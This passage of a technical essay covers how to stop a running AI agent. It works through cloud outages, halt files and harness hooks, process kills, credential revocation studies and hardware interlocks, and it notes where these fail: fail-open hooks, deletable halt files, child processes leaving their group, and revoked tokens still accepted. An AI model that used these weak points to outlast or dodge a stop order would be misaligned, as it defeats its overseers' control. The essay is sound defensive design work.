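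Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 affected email, Teams, the Copilot assistant, the Defender security software, and Intune, which companies use to manage staff devices, among other services. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden defect in Windows that made overloaded gateway servers unresponsive. The defect surfaced only when planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from the Teams chat service and the North American peak coincided. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) reports that a system meant to contain such failures also failed. A company could have planned to detect a misbehaving Copilot agent with Defender, alert people by email, coordinate in Teams and lock the machine through Intune. All four safeguards, and the agent itself, would have depended on Microsoft.

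The day after the outage began, a faulty dosing system put too much chlorine into a hotel pool at the Phantasialand theme park in Germany. Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft’s Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*, reports that 15 guests were hurt and that no Microsoft service controlled the dosing. The operator said the disruption had stopped an automatic email alert from arriving, according to EconoTimes' *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (2026). On that account, the outage stopped the alert but did not cause the chlorine fault, so this was a coincidence of the kind the squared term in the formula counts, not a common-cause failure of the equipment and its alarm. The coincidence was dangerous because the warning depended on a service the hotel did not run, whereas a siren beside the pool would not have needed email.

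An assessor who considers only people who might want to disable a halt channel will miss most of the ways it can fail. The Facebook, Rogers and Microsoft outages all began with mistakes or hidden defects, not attacks. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, finds that the year's major outages came mainly from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

### Intervention levels and their owners

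The dependency list often ends at equipment that belongs to somebody else. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) for lawmakers considering "kill switch" bills. The paper describes the places where someone could stop an AI system, which it calls intervention levels. They range from the chips and buildings that run a system to the software and communications links through which it acts. Each level has one or more owners, meaning whoever has technical control there and can carry out a shutdown order. The owner need not be the company that built the AI system or the one using it.

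At every level, actions range from narrow to broad. An owner can block one network address or cut the connections between many, and can disconnect one chip in a data centre or the entire building. Broader actions cause more disruption to people uninvolved in the incident, so Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will halt the incident.

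The right level also depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider may be able to cut off only that person's access. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a closed environment without its operator's knowledge may require owners at several levels to coordinate broader action, and the operator may not know which owners to call.

The more independent a halt channel is of the agent, the more it may stop besides the agent. A cancel command in the harness stops only one task, but it relies on the agent's own software and computer. Disconnecting a whole data centre relies on neither, but it also stops every other customer. A designer can reduce this conflict by giving the agent its own machine, network connection and power circuit. Someone can then disconnect the agent at a level it does not control without also shutting down other systems, such as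 payroll. This costs money and is impossible for some hosted agents, whose owners may not be able to choose which machine the agent runs on.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at each level where someone could halt it. Such a duty would give an operator more levels to choose from, but these are independent only if their owners can be reached and can act separately. Two levels run by one cloud company may depend on the same login system and on-call engineer.

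According to Feldgoise and colleagues, whoever orders a shutdown may first need to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention will halt it, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. An organisation can collect the contact details long before an emergency. Each outside item on the dependency list should have a named owner, a telephone number, and a second way to reach that person which does not use the agent's network or the owner's. The organisation should have a paper copy of the list, since a copy in its cloud storage may be unreachable in an emergency.

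## Halt files and process termination on the agent's own machine

Someone who can get to the agent's computer, as Yue did, can stop the agent without help from an outside company. They can create a halt file, which blocks the agent from acting as long as it exists at an agreed place on the disk, or have the operating system end the agent's program. Each method can work in some cases where the other fails, but both require the computer to respond.

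### How a halt file works

A person creates an empty file at a fixed path, by typing one command or clicking an icon that runs it. Before every tool call, a small check looks for the file. If the file is there, the harness refuses the call. *Panic Command (The Kill Switch)*, an add-on for Claude Code, works this way with a file named HALT in the project's `.claude` folder. A stricter version looks like this:

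```
before every tool call:
    look for /srv/halt/HALT, giving up after 2 seconds
    if the folder is readable and the file is absent:
        run the tool
    otherwise:
        refuse the call and end the run
```

A strict halt-file check runs the tool only if it confirms that the file is absent. It blocks the call if the file is present, the folder can't be read, or the disk doesn't respond. The more obvious check, "if the file exists, block the call", can run the tool in the last two cases, because many programming languages report a file as absent when the program lacks permission to look. The strict check is fail-closed, meaning that it stops the agent when it loses its signal, and the obvious one is fail-open. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends fail-closed controls, but its first sample switch treats a missing setting as permission to continue.

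A halt file is a latched stop, because it stays until someone deletes it. It survives a crash or a reboot if it is on an ordinary disk, but it could vanish from a temporary folder, since many systems empty those at startup. HUMMBL's *Kill Switch*, a commercial version, keeps the state of a whole fleet of agents in one file and replaces that file in a single step, so no agent reads a half-written one. HUMMBL advertises a halt in under two seconds, but its agents check the file only before each action, so they can stop that quickly only if their current actions finish in time.

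### Where the check runs

A harness's developer can build in the halt-file check. Other people can add it with a hook, a small user-registered program that the harness runs at set points. Claude Code's *Hooks reference* describes a hook that runs before each tool call and blocks the call by exiting with code 2. Exiting with code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, normally lets the call through. A mistyped path to the hook's script normally does too, so an owner can set up a halt file that the harness never checks.

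Coding agents differ in what they do when a hook breaks. The table compares the rules for Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot and Cursor, with Cursor's taken from its *Hooks* documentation. "Proceeds" means that the agent's ordinary permission rules apply.

| Agent | If the hook crashes | If the hook times out | Can the owner make both block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Call usually proceeds | Call proceeds | Yes, with one setting |
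| Copilot, hook run as a local command | Agent denies the call | Call proceeds | No, timeouts always let the call proceed |
| Cursor | Call proceeds | Call proceeds | Yes, with one setting |

GitHub applies its timeout rule even to hooks that administrators install as policy, reasoning that a slow hook should not silently block work. That is reasonable for a style checker but wrong for an emergency stop. Claude Code's default time limit for a local hook is ten minutes. If the halt file were on a network drive that had stopped responding, the agent would pause for ten minutes, as if the halt had worked, and then resume. The file should therefore be on a local disk, and the check should time out and refuse the call well before the harness's own limit.

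A fail-closed setting does not help when a hook script wrongly returns "allow". In August 2026, a Cursor user on Windows reported in *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* that an agent had read files a hook was meant to protect. The user had switched on the fail-closed setting, and the script denied access when run by hand. A staff member explained that Cursor was putting an invisible character at the start of the hook's input. The script could not parse the input, and its error handler fell back to "allow". Once the user removed the character, the block worked. A halt hook can avoid this fault by ignoring its input, since it needs to check only one path, not the agent's next action.

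Blocking a tool call does not end the run, so the model may try another route. In Claude Code, the hook can also return `continue: false`, which stops the agent entirely. According to OpenAI's *Hooks* in May 2026, a pre-tool hook that returned the same instruction in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced an error, and the tool call went ahead. A halt hook that worked in Claude Code could therefore have failed to stop either the tool call or the agent when copied to Codex.

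### Who may create and delete the file

The agent must be able to see the halt file but not delete it, and it must not be able to edit the hook or its settings. A coding agent can normally delete a halt file inside the project folder, because it can write there. Making the file read-only does not prevent this on Linux or macOS, where permission to delete a file comes from the folder that holds it.

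The folder, the hook's script and its settings should therefore belong to an administrator account, while the agent runs under an ordinary one. GitHub enforces part of this for Copilot's policy hooks on Linux and macOS. An administrator must own the files that define the policy hooks, no other account can have write access to those files, and the user's setting for disabling all hooks doesn't affect policy hooks. An agent with administrator rights could still undo all these protections.

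### What a halt file misses

Creating a halt file requires no network, cloud console or online login service, so someone sitting at the machine could have done it during the Facebook or Rogers outage. This method's weaknesses are mostly inside the computer itself.

The check runs before a tool call, so it cannot stop one already under way. If the agent has just started a script that deletes 10,000 files one at a time, the script will run to the end. The check also misses any tool that the hook does not cover. OpenAI called its pre-tool hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary" for two reasons. The hook missed web searches and some shell commands, and Codex could often do the same work through another tool.

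A single setting can turn hooks off. Codex also skips any user-installed hook that has changed since the user last approved it, so fixing a typo in the check disables it until someone reviews the change.

A relative path such as `.claude/HALT` points to a different file depending on the folder the check runs from, so an agent working in another project won't see the halt file. Cursor runs hooks from different folders depending on who installed them, and Codex runs them from the session's working folder. The check should use an absolute path.

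A halt file may also stop sub-agents on the same machine, since Claude Code runs the configured hooks inside them. It usually won't stop agents in the cloud. Claude Code's cloud sessions and Cursor's cloud agents don't read the hooks in a user's personal settings on a laptop, and Cursor runs no hooks during a cloud agent's early read-only turns. A hook saved with the project's code is copied to the cloud, but it checks for the halt file on the cloud machine's disk, where nobody has created one.

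### Stopping at once or at a safe point

A harness can also watch for a stop order while it works. It then needs a rule for the step in progress. Eino, an open-source framework for building agents, offers three, which CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* sets out:

- Stop at once. This limits further harm but may leave a tool's work half done.
- Stop after the model's current reply. The reply is complete, and the harness does not carry out the actions it requests.
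- Stop after the current tool calls. Their effects are complete, but the agent keeps acting until the slowest call ends.

A developer can combine the last two, so that the agent stops at whichever point comes first. CloudWeGo advises always setting a timeout in case a call hangs. When the timeout expires, Eino switches to an immediate stop, but the agent could keep acting until then. The payment agent in the earlier example sends two payments a second, so a ten-second timeout could let through 20 more wrong ones.

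Some of Eino's defaults are better suited to a user changing their mind than to an emergency. Cancelling affects only the main agent unless the developer chooses to include its sub-agents. CloudWeGo advises leaving that option off when in doubt, but including sub-agents is safer for an emergency stop. If the developer has switched on saved progress, the next launch can also resume the interrupted task automatically, so the stop does not latch. An immediate stop may also leave background tools running, as happened in the frameworks Khan tested.

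### Ending the process and its children

The operating system can end a program even if the harness fails to respond. On Linux and macOS, it can send SIGTERM, which lets the program clean up but which the program can ignore, or SIGKILL, which the program cannot catch or ignore.

Killing the harness alone may leave its work running. When an agent runs a command, the harness starts a separate process, called a child. If the harness stops, the child becomes an orphan, which the operating system assigns to a new parent and leaves running. A script deleting 10,000 files could therefore continue after the agent that started it has stopped.

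Unix systems put related processes in a group so that one signal can reach them all. A child process can leave its group by starting a new session, which takes one extra word on the command line. Mistral recommends this to users of its coding agent, Vibe, who want a hook's background process to keep running. An agent that runs shell commands can do the same without intending to escape a stop.

Linux has a stronger version, the control group, which a process stays in even if it starts a new session. Most Linux systems manage services with systemd, which by default sends SIGTERM to the whole control group, waits for a set time, and then sends SIGKILL to whatever remains, according to the manual page *systemd.kill(5)*. An owner who runs the agent as a service can do all this with one stop command. Another setting, which Debian lists as "process", kills only the main program and leaves the orphans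 running. Even the default misses jobs that the agent has handed to a scheduler or a container service, because those belong to another control group.

Ordinary computers have built-in supervisors that restart killed programs. In *Can we disable KeepAlive temporarily for launchctl?*, a developer describes sending SIGTERM to a program on a Mac. The system's supervisor was set to keep the program alive and relaunched it immediately. OpenClaw's Mac app likewise restarts the agent's main program after a crash.

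The halt file helps here because a restarted agent finds it before its first tool call. On a single machine, the earlier shutdown sequence therefore consists of creating the file to block new actions, telling the supervisor to stop the service, and killing anything left in the group to end actions already running.

### Poison pills in server clusters

Operators of server clusters have a similar problem. A cluster is a set of computers, called nodes, that share work and often a disk. If one node stops responding, the others cannot detect whether it has crashed or is still writing to the disk. If another node takes over its work while it is still writing, the two can corrupt the data. Before taking over, the other nodes therefore "fence" the unresponsive node by resetting it or turning it off.

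Pacemaker, a widely used cluster manager, can do this through a shared disk. ClusterLabs, the project behind it, calls the method a "disk-based poison pill". The disk holds a message slot for each node, and a small program called SBD runs on each node and constantly reads that node's slot. To fence a node, another node writes "reset" or "off" in its slot, and SBD immediately carries out the command. The slot is a halt file with a dedicated reader, which does not wait for the next tool call. According to Debian's *sbd*, SBD runs at high priority and locks itself into memory, so a program that uses too much of the computer's resources is less likely to keep it from running.

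SBD also guards against its own failure with a hardware timer, the watchdog, which it regularly resets, but only after successfully reading most of the cluster's message disks. If SBD crashes or hangs, the timer runs out and reboots the node. In Debian's example, the timer lasts 15 seconds, and the node that sent the order waits 30 seconds before treating it as delivered. By then the target should have either obeyed or rebooted, so the sender does not need a reply from the target, which may be unable to give one. SUSE's *Configuring Disk-Based SBD in an Existing High Availability Cluster* (2026) advises against using a software timer in production, because it cannot reboot a computer whose processors are all stuck.

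Two of SBD's defaults favour keeping the service up. A node that loses most of its message disks keeps running if it is healthy and can still reach most of the cluster, although the cluster cannot reliably fence anything in that state. A fenced node is also allowed to rejoin after rebooting. With the "clean" start mode, the stop latches, so the node stays out until someone clears its slot by hand.

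An organisation that runs agents on its own cluster could use SBD directly, provided the agents don't have administrator rights, which would let them stop SBD. On a single computer, a small program running under another account could check for the halt file every second and kill the agent's control group when the file appears. This would stop a long-running script that a check before each tool call misses.

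### Score on the dependency list

The table assumes that the agent runs under an ordinary account on an office computer, that an administrator controls the halt file and the check for it, and that the person stopping the agent is at the keyboard.

| Item | What the halt file and the kill need | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The agent's computer, still responding to commands | Shared |
| Operating system | The system that runs the check and ends processes | Shared; exposed if the agent has administrator rights |
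| Network | Nothing | Not needed |
| Name lookup | Nothing | Not needed |
| Identity service | Nothing, if the computer checks the password itself | Not needed |
| Cloud provider | Nothing | Not needed |
| Power | The computer's own supply | Shared, but harmless if all the agent's work ends with it |
| Staff access | Someone in the room who can log in and knows the commands | Separate |

If the operator logs in remotely, the network and usually name lookup become shared dependencies. If the computer is rented from a cloud company, the provider becomes one too. Even when the operator is at the keyboard, the halt file and process termination have the same two weaknesses, so they do not count as independent channels.

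## Revoking the agent's credentials

If the agent's computer is frozen or out of reach, the owner can revoke the agent's credentials so that the services it uses stop accepting them. Yue could in principle have done this from an airport by revoking the mail login she had given OpenClaw. Revocation does not stop the agent's local work, and the owner may find it hard to confirm because it takes effect on other people's computers.

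### Tokens, issuers and cached permission

An agent usually proves its authority with a token, a piece of data that a service accepts as evidence that the holder may do certain things until a set time. The issuer, the program that creates tokens, is normally part of the identity service that also checks people's passwords. Often a gateway between the agent and a tool inspects the token and admits or refuses the request.

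Many gateways don't check every request with the issuer because that would be slow. Some check only the token's signature and expiry time. Others check with the issuer once and store the result (cached authorisation). Both kinds can keep accepting a revoked token until it expires or the gateway receives notice of the revocation.

Agents can also delegate some of their authority. An agent that books travel might give a sub-agent a narrower token that works only for hotels, and the sub-agent might pass that authority to a program at another company. Revoking the first token does not necessarily revoke the others, because each is a separate credential. The owner therefore needs a record of the credentials each agent holds and the authority it has passed on.

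### One revocation from issuer to effect boundary

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the path of a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. A sender notifies one or more receivers of the revocation, and each receiver passes the notice to the gateways it is responsible for.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No other computer has the notice |
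| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice | The notice has not arrived |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The receiver may not have stored it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it | Gateways may still accept the token |
| C4 | Every listed gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt | Calls admitted earlier may still take effect |
| C5 | No guarded effect occurred during a set observation period | Unlisted gateways and later calls remain unchecked |

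An operator needs evidence from C4 and C5, because the agent can still be working after the earlier stages succeed. Liu and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible runs in which the receivers store the notice. In one run, every gateway then blocks the agent. In the other, the last link to one gateway fails and a call gets through. The records up to C3 are identical in both runs, so nobody who has only those records can tell whether every gateway blocked the agent.

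They then created the second situation on 16 rented servers. Eight were gateways. The rest included two receivers, the services that stored files and database records, and an issuer running Keycloak, an open-source identity server. Each receiver was responsible for four gateways. In each round, the researchers ended a login and sent 225 calls. Each call would create a file or database record if a gateway admitted it.

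When every link worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The researchers next blocked only the link between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways did not get the notice, and all 112 calls assigned to them took effect. After the researchers restored the link, the gateways again refused every call. The counts were the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of servers. About half the calls got through only because the researchers had cut off half the gateways, so the counts don't estimate how often revocation fails in practice.

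The team also tested a live agent running on gpt-4.1-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. It attempted ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. After the agent's first tool call, the researchers revoked its login and waited for both receivers to verify the notice. Where the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across 17 of the 20 runs, and none had any effect. Where the notice stopped at the receivers, the agent made 344 more calls. All of them got through, and 145 changed files or records. The agent completed its task in only 4 of the 60 runs across all conditions, so these counts are a poor guide to what a more capable agent would do. They do show that an agent may keep working after a revocation that looks successful.

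A second delivery route alone would not have fixed this. Keycloak can send notices or let receivers collect them, but once a receiver acknowledges a notice, Keycloak treats it as delivered and stops offering it. A missing receipt from a gateway needs to trigger a retry. To collect receipts from every gateway, an operator needs a complete list of them, which someone has to compile before the emergency.

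### Queued work that no longer needs the token

Even if every gateway refuses the agent, its earlier requests may still take effect. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a case in which an operator takes three sensible steps but the agent's work continues.

Suppose an agent has reserved something with an outside provider and queued a message telling a remote worker program to complete the transaction. The operator then cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees that its process has exited. All three reports are accurate, but the worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase because the message was already in the queue. The worker doesn't need the agent's process to do this, and the provider may not check the original token again at the final step.

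Asking each system whether it has any work left can also give the wrong answer. One provider might report an empty outgoing queue just before sending a purchase order, and another might report an empty incoming queue just before accepting it. Both reports would be accurate when made, but neither would show the order. Zhu and Wang therefore require every message sent to be matched to a record of what happened to it.

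In their remedy, the issuer gives each grant of authority a version number. To stop the agent, the issuer retires the current version, so nobody can create new tokens under it. Each service where effects occur then installs a fence, a rule that rejects any action relying on the retired version, whichever program submits it. The provider's fence now rejects the queued purchase, because the worker is relying on the retired version. Some actions may get through after the issuer retires the version but before a service installs its fence. The service must produce a receipt for each one, so that the operator knows what to look for afterwards.

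The procedure ends in one of three verdicts:

- Stopped: every listed service has a fence, and receipts account for all earlier work.
- Not stopped: there is evidence of something that can still act, such as an open task or an undelivered message.
- Cannot tell: evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

A timeout never changes the status from "cannot tell" to "stopped", because a tired operator in an emergency may take a silent screen as a sign that the agent has stopped. "Stopped" means only that the revoked credentials can cause no new effects at the listed services. Purchases already made with them still stand.

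Zhu and Wang tried the method on 17 small cases, and all 17 produced the results they had specified. In two, the operator only cancelled the task, and a late effect went through after the cancellation was acknowledged. In another, the issuer retired the authority but no service had a fence, and the late effect again went through. The fence blocked the same kind of effect in two other cases, and it also held after a restart and against a process using outdated records. The effects were harmless entries in a local ledger, so the suite tests the logic but not any real provider.

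Getting providers to install fences is harder. If a bank or mail service offers neither a fence nor a reliable record of pending work, the operator is left with "cannot tell". An organisation can get part of the benefit by sending all the agent's actions through its own gateway, as in Khan's fix for the agent frameworks. The gateway can hold queued actions and check authority again just before releasing them.

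### Short-lived tokens and active revocation

An owner can remove an agent's access by refusing to renew its token and waiting for it to expire, or by telling services to reject the token immediately. Expiry works without sending the gateways a message, provided they check the expiry time and their clocks are right. However, the agent can keep its access for up to the token's full lifetime.

Temporary credentials from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Credentials issued when a person or program takes on a role (a named set of permissions) last an hour by default and at most 12 hours, according to AWS's security blog.

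Nobody can revoke an AWS temporary credential after it is issued. But AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that the service checks the credential's permissions at every request, so removing them has much the same effect. The change may take a few minutes to reach every part of AWS.

An edit to a Google Cloud access policy typically takes effect in 2 minutes but can take 7 minutes or longer, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. Changes to group membership can take hours, and Google Cloud warns that removing an account from a group is generally slower than adding one. In March 2020, a fault caused Google Cloud to use group memberships that were at one point nine hours out of date, but it did not affect roles granted directly to users. In an emergency, an owner should therefore deny the agent access by name, and not just remove it from a group.

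The table applies these delays to the earlier example of an agent sending 120 wrong payments a minute. It leaves out the time people take to react and the payments already in the bank's queue, and it assumes the payments stop when the credential stops working.

| Method | Delay | Wrong payments during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Let a 5-minute token expire | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 600 |
| Let AWS's shortest temporary credential expire | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 1,800 |
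| Let a default AWS role session expire | Up to 1 hour | Up to 7,200 |
| Let AWS's longest temporary credential expire | Up to 36 hours | Up to 259,200 |
| Edit a Google Cloud policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | Typically 240, potentially 840 or more |
| Remove the agent from a Google Cloud group | Several minutes to potentially hours | 7,200 for each hour |

Active revocation is usually faster than waiting for a long-lived token, but it has no guaranteed maximum, because a gateway that never receives the notice never acts on it. Using both methods gives the better result in each case:

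**worst-case delay = the smaller of the token's lifetime and the time for the revocation to reach the slowest gateway**

If a token lasts five minutes and a revocation notice normally arrives in two, the agent usually loses access within two minutes. If the notice gets lost, the agent loses access within five, when the token expires. These limits hold only if the issuer refuses renewals from the moment of the order.

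Liu and colleagues compared ten ways of distributing revocations in a simulation with 1,000 gateways. When a fifth of the direct deliveries failed, gateways that were sent notices and passed missed ones to each other let through an average of 0.9 calls each after revocation. Gateways that checked a log every ten seconds let through about 51 each, with somewhat less traffic. Tokens that expire after sixty seconds failed the researchers' requirements because expiry produces no record that a particular revocation was enforced. An operator relying on expiry has to wait out the token's full lifetime and then check for effects.

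Checking with the issuer before every action avoids relying on cached permissions, but it took about 75 times as many messages as sending out notices. It also disrupted a fifth of legitimate work when gateways refused any request they could not check. These drawbacks may be acceptable for large payments but excessive for reading a calendar. Very short-lived tokens also disrupt legitimate work, because every healthy agent stops soon after the issuer fails. A related method, in which permissions lapse unless someone keeps renewing them, is meant for cases where no stop order can arrive.

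### The manual steps in one product

The delay also includes the time it takes to operate the controls. Okta, which sells identity services, has a "kill switch" for AI agents that was a manual procedure as of June 2026. An administrator had to disable the agent's record, then the application linked to it, and then the authorisation server, which issues the tokens. These steps prevent the agent from getting new tokens, but existing tokens keep working until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them.

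An emergency stop takes four tasks, and an administrator who does the first three may believe the job is finished. Other agents that get tokens from the same authorisation server would presumably lose access too. Nothing triggers the procedure automatically. Until Okta releases automatic triggers, it advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions. A customer could also write a script that performs all four tasks from one command, which would bring the procedure closer to the single action that ISO 13850 requires for a machine's emergency stop.

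### Agents that share a credential

Organisations often give several agents the same credential because it is easier to manage, but revoking it then stops all of them. AWS, for example, has a "Revoke active sessions" button for a role. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button denies access to everyone who took on the role before it was pressed, or who does so in roughly the next 30 seconds. If ten agents share the role and one is faulty, the button also cuts off the nine healthy ones.

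It may also stop the runaway agent only briefly. After those 30 seconds, any agent that still has permission to take on the role, including the runaway one, can start a new session. The stop stays in effect only if the administrator also removes that permission, which can't be done for one agent alone when agents share an identity.

The simplest protection is to give every agent its own identity, and preferably a separate token for each task. An administrator can then block one agent by name and see in the logs which agent did what. These identities should be set up before the agents are deployed, since separating ten agents that share a key is slow work during an incident.

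Separate identities do not settle what to do about an agent that works for several others. Suppose a refunds agent and a deliveries agent both use the same address-checking agent, and the refunds agent goes wrong. Revoking everything downstream of the refunds agent would also halt deliveries. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose authority as:

**agents to cut off = reach(G) − reach(G without e)**

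Here G is the record of all delegations, e is the delegation being withdrawn, and "reach" means every agent with at least one unbroken chain of delegations back to an original grant. The address checker still has a chain through the deliveries agent, so it keeps working. A sub-agent that got its authority only from the refunds agent loses that authority, even if another company runs it. The researchers replayed 500 recorded workflow runs and found 320 cases in which cutting off everything downstream would have stopped an agent that had another valid source of authority. The rule preserved the agent's authority in all 320.

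The rule assumes that any one valid grant is enough, so it does not suit an agent that needs two approvals. When stopping several agents at once, the program has to remove all their delegations before working out which agents still have authority. If the refunds and deliveries agents both go wrong, a program that handles each withdrawal separately will count the other agent as a valid source of authority for the address checker each time, and will leave the checker running.

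The address checker may also be partway through refund work. Under Zhu and Wang's method, that work stops unless the service explicitly moves it to a different, currently valid grant that is sufficient by itself. Without this rule, work that the refunds agent started could continue under the deliveries agent's name. This bookkeeping takes time to build, and an organisation without it may have to choose between halting healthy agents and leaving a faulty one running. Halting the healthy agents is the better choice if each has a tolerable safe state, because they can resume later with new credentials, while some of the faulty agent's effects may be permanent.

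### Google Cloud and Cloudflare, June 2025

Revoking a credential depends on the identity service being available. On 12 June 2025, a policy change containing blank fields reached Google Cloud's data centres worldwide within seconds. It repeatedly crashed Service Control, the program that helps check whether each request is authorised and within its limits. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, reprints Google's incident report. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished disabling the faulty code within 40, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's status page was also down, so its first public notice came about an hour into the outage. Some customers' monitoring failed along with the services it covered.

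BTW Media's *One policy every region* reports that the identity service was among the products returning errors, while existing servers were not directly affected. Removing an agent's permissions requires a request to Google Cloud, so an owner could not have counted on it working. The agent's own requests to Google would often have failed for the same reason. But an agent on an existing server could have kept using a payment service outside Google Cloud, and its owner would have had to revoke that credential with the payment company.

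Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that requests still go through when one of its checks breaks. This is sensible for the quota checks that caused the outage. If Google also made permission checks fail open, a future fault could let a revoked agent back in.

Smaller faults can affect revocation alone. According to the incident history in Google Cloud's *Service Health*, some customers could not add or remove users from projects for 91 minutes in June 2023, and for almost four hours in June 2022, access changes took unusually long to apply.

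Cloudflare, which provides network and security services, had an outage on the same day because part of its storage relied on an outside cloud provider that had failed. Hartman and Desai (2025) report in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* that, for customers of its access-control product, every login that relied on a person's identity failed, but programs could still log in with service tokens. An agent with a service token could therefore have kept logging in after the staff responsible for it were locked out. Most people also lost access to Cloudflare's dashboard, and an emergency override for disconnecting its device software was unavailable because it relied on the same storage. Cloudflare's programming interface still worked, so an administrator with a key and a prepared command could have made changes without the dashboard.

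### AWS, October 2025

AWS says it has one central system, in Northern Virginia, for changing permissions in all its commercial regions. Each region uses a read-only copy of the permissions to approve or refuse requests. If a region loses contact with Virginia, it keeps approving requests from its copy, but customers may be unable to remove an agent's permissions.

Short-lived credentials don't solve this, because programs can still obtain new ones for at least 24 hours during such a disruption. Long-term access keys keep working indefinitely. An agent with a 15-minute credential could keep renewing it because its owner would have no way to record that the agent should be refused. At 120 payments a minute, the agent could make 172,800 payments in a day.

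Part of this happened on 19 and 20 October 2025, in the outage that also disabled PlanetScale's management system. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives these times, all Pacific:

| Service | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Existing virtual servers | Kept running | Throughout |
| Sign-in to the AWS console | More failures for ordinary AWS users; customers whose single sign-on ran in Virginia could not use it | 11:51 PM to 1:25 AM |
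| Issuing of temporary credentials in Virginia | Errors and delays | 11:51 PM to 1:19 AM, and 8:31 to 9:59 AM |
| Customer support cases | Customers could not open or update them | 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM |

AWS also describes its permissions service as impaired until about 1:20 AM, but doesn't specify whether changes to permissions failed. Someone who was already signed in might have been able to revoke credentials during that time, but many administrators could not have signed in to try. Revocation was probably possible again from 1:25 AM.

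Shutting down the agent's virtual server might not have worked either. AWS's management software needs an active lease on a physical machine before it can change the state of the virtual servers there. These leases began to lapse during the outage, and AWS did not restore them all until 5:28 AM. An owner with a direct connection to the server could still have logged in and killed the agent's process, since the server was healthy.

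AWS's *Appendix A* advises customers to create an emergency administrator account in advance, give it all the permissions it will need, and lock its credentials in a vault. Creating an account or adding permissions may be impossible during the emergency. The prepared account lets an administrator log in, but withdrawing an agent's permissions still requires the central system. With a gateway that the organisation controls and a list of blocked agents that staff can edit locally, staff could stop any agent action that passes through the gateway without relying on the central system.

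### Score on the dependency list

In the table's scenario, the agent runs on an office computer and acts through cloud services, and an administrator in the same office revokes its credentials from a laptop.

| Item | What the revocation needs | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The administrator's laptop; the agent's computer can be frozen | Separate |
| Operating system | The laptop's system | Separate |
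| Network | The office line to the issuer, and the issuer's links to every gateway | Shared |
| Name lookup | A way for the laptop to find the issuer | Shared |
| Identity service | The issuer, both to admit the administrator and to record the revocation | Shared; exposed if the agent can create credentials or change permissions |
| Cloud provider | The companies that run the issuer and the gateways | Shared |
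| Power | The laptop's battery and the providers' data centres | Shared, but harmless for any service that loses power itself |
| Staff access | An administrator who can sign in and knows every credential the agent holds | Separate, unless sign-in codes arrive in a mailbox the agent controls |

A halt file depends only on the agent's computer, while revocation depends mainly on the network and identity service, so few single faults would disable both. However, neither would stop an agent that is deleting local files on a frozen computer.

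## Hardware interlocks and power cutoffs

Cutting the power stops an agent that is deleting local files even if the computer has frozen, because the computer does not have to respond. A hardware interlock stops a machine in a similar way, using a circuit that withholds energy from a motor or valve unless certain physical conditions hold, such as a safety gate being closed. Both methods work without the model, the harness or the operating system, but they depend on wiring, which people can get wrong or forget about.

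### How a hard-wired stop works

An emergency stop button has normally closed contacts, which carry current while the machine runs. Pressing the button opens the contacts, which interrupts the current and stops the machine. Dahlen's *What are the attributes of an emergency stop pushbutton?* treats normally closed contacts as a critical requirement because they allow continuous monitoring. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so the machine stops and someone finds the fault. If the contacts were normally open, nobody would notice a broken wire until they pressed the button in an emergency and the machine kept running.

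The current goes to a safety relay, which controls two heavy-duty switches called contactors. As the manual *E-Stop Safety Relay* requires, both are wired in series on the motor's power supply, so opening either one stops the machine. The second contactor is needed because contacts that carry heavy current can weld shut. Each contactor also has a small monitoring contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that shows whether they opened. If one contactor has welded, the relay prevents the machine from restarting. This exposes the fault at the next stop, before the other contactor has had long to fail.

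Many motor drives have a function called safe torque off, which electronically prevents the drive from supplying the energy that turns the motor. A raised load could still fall, so a hoist also needs a brake that electricity holds open and a spring applies when power is lost. Valves can work the same way, but the designer has to decide whether the spring should open or close the valve, based on which state is safe. A fuel valve should normally spring shut, while a cooling-water valve may need to spring open.

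A stop circuit cuts power only to the equipment wired into it. Epson warns in a robot manual that the controller's emergency stop removes power from the robot's motors but does not cut external power supplies. Epson also advises against relying on the controller to switch off other equipment, because a faulty output card cannot turn off the equipment it controls. A heater or laser on a separate supply needs its own contactor in the stop circuit.

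### Where the interlock sits when an agent gives the orders

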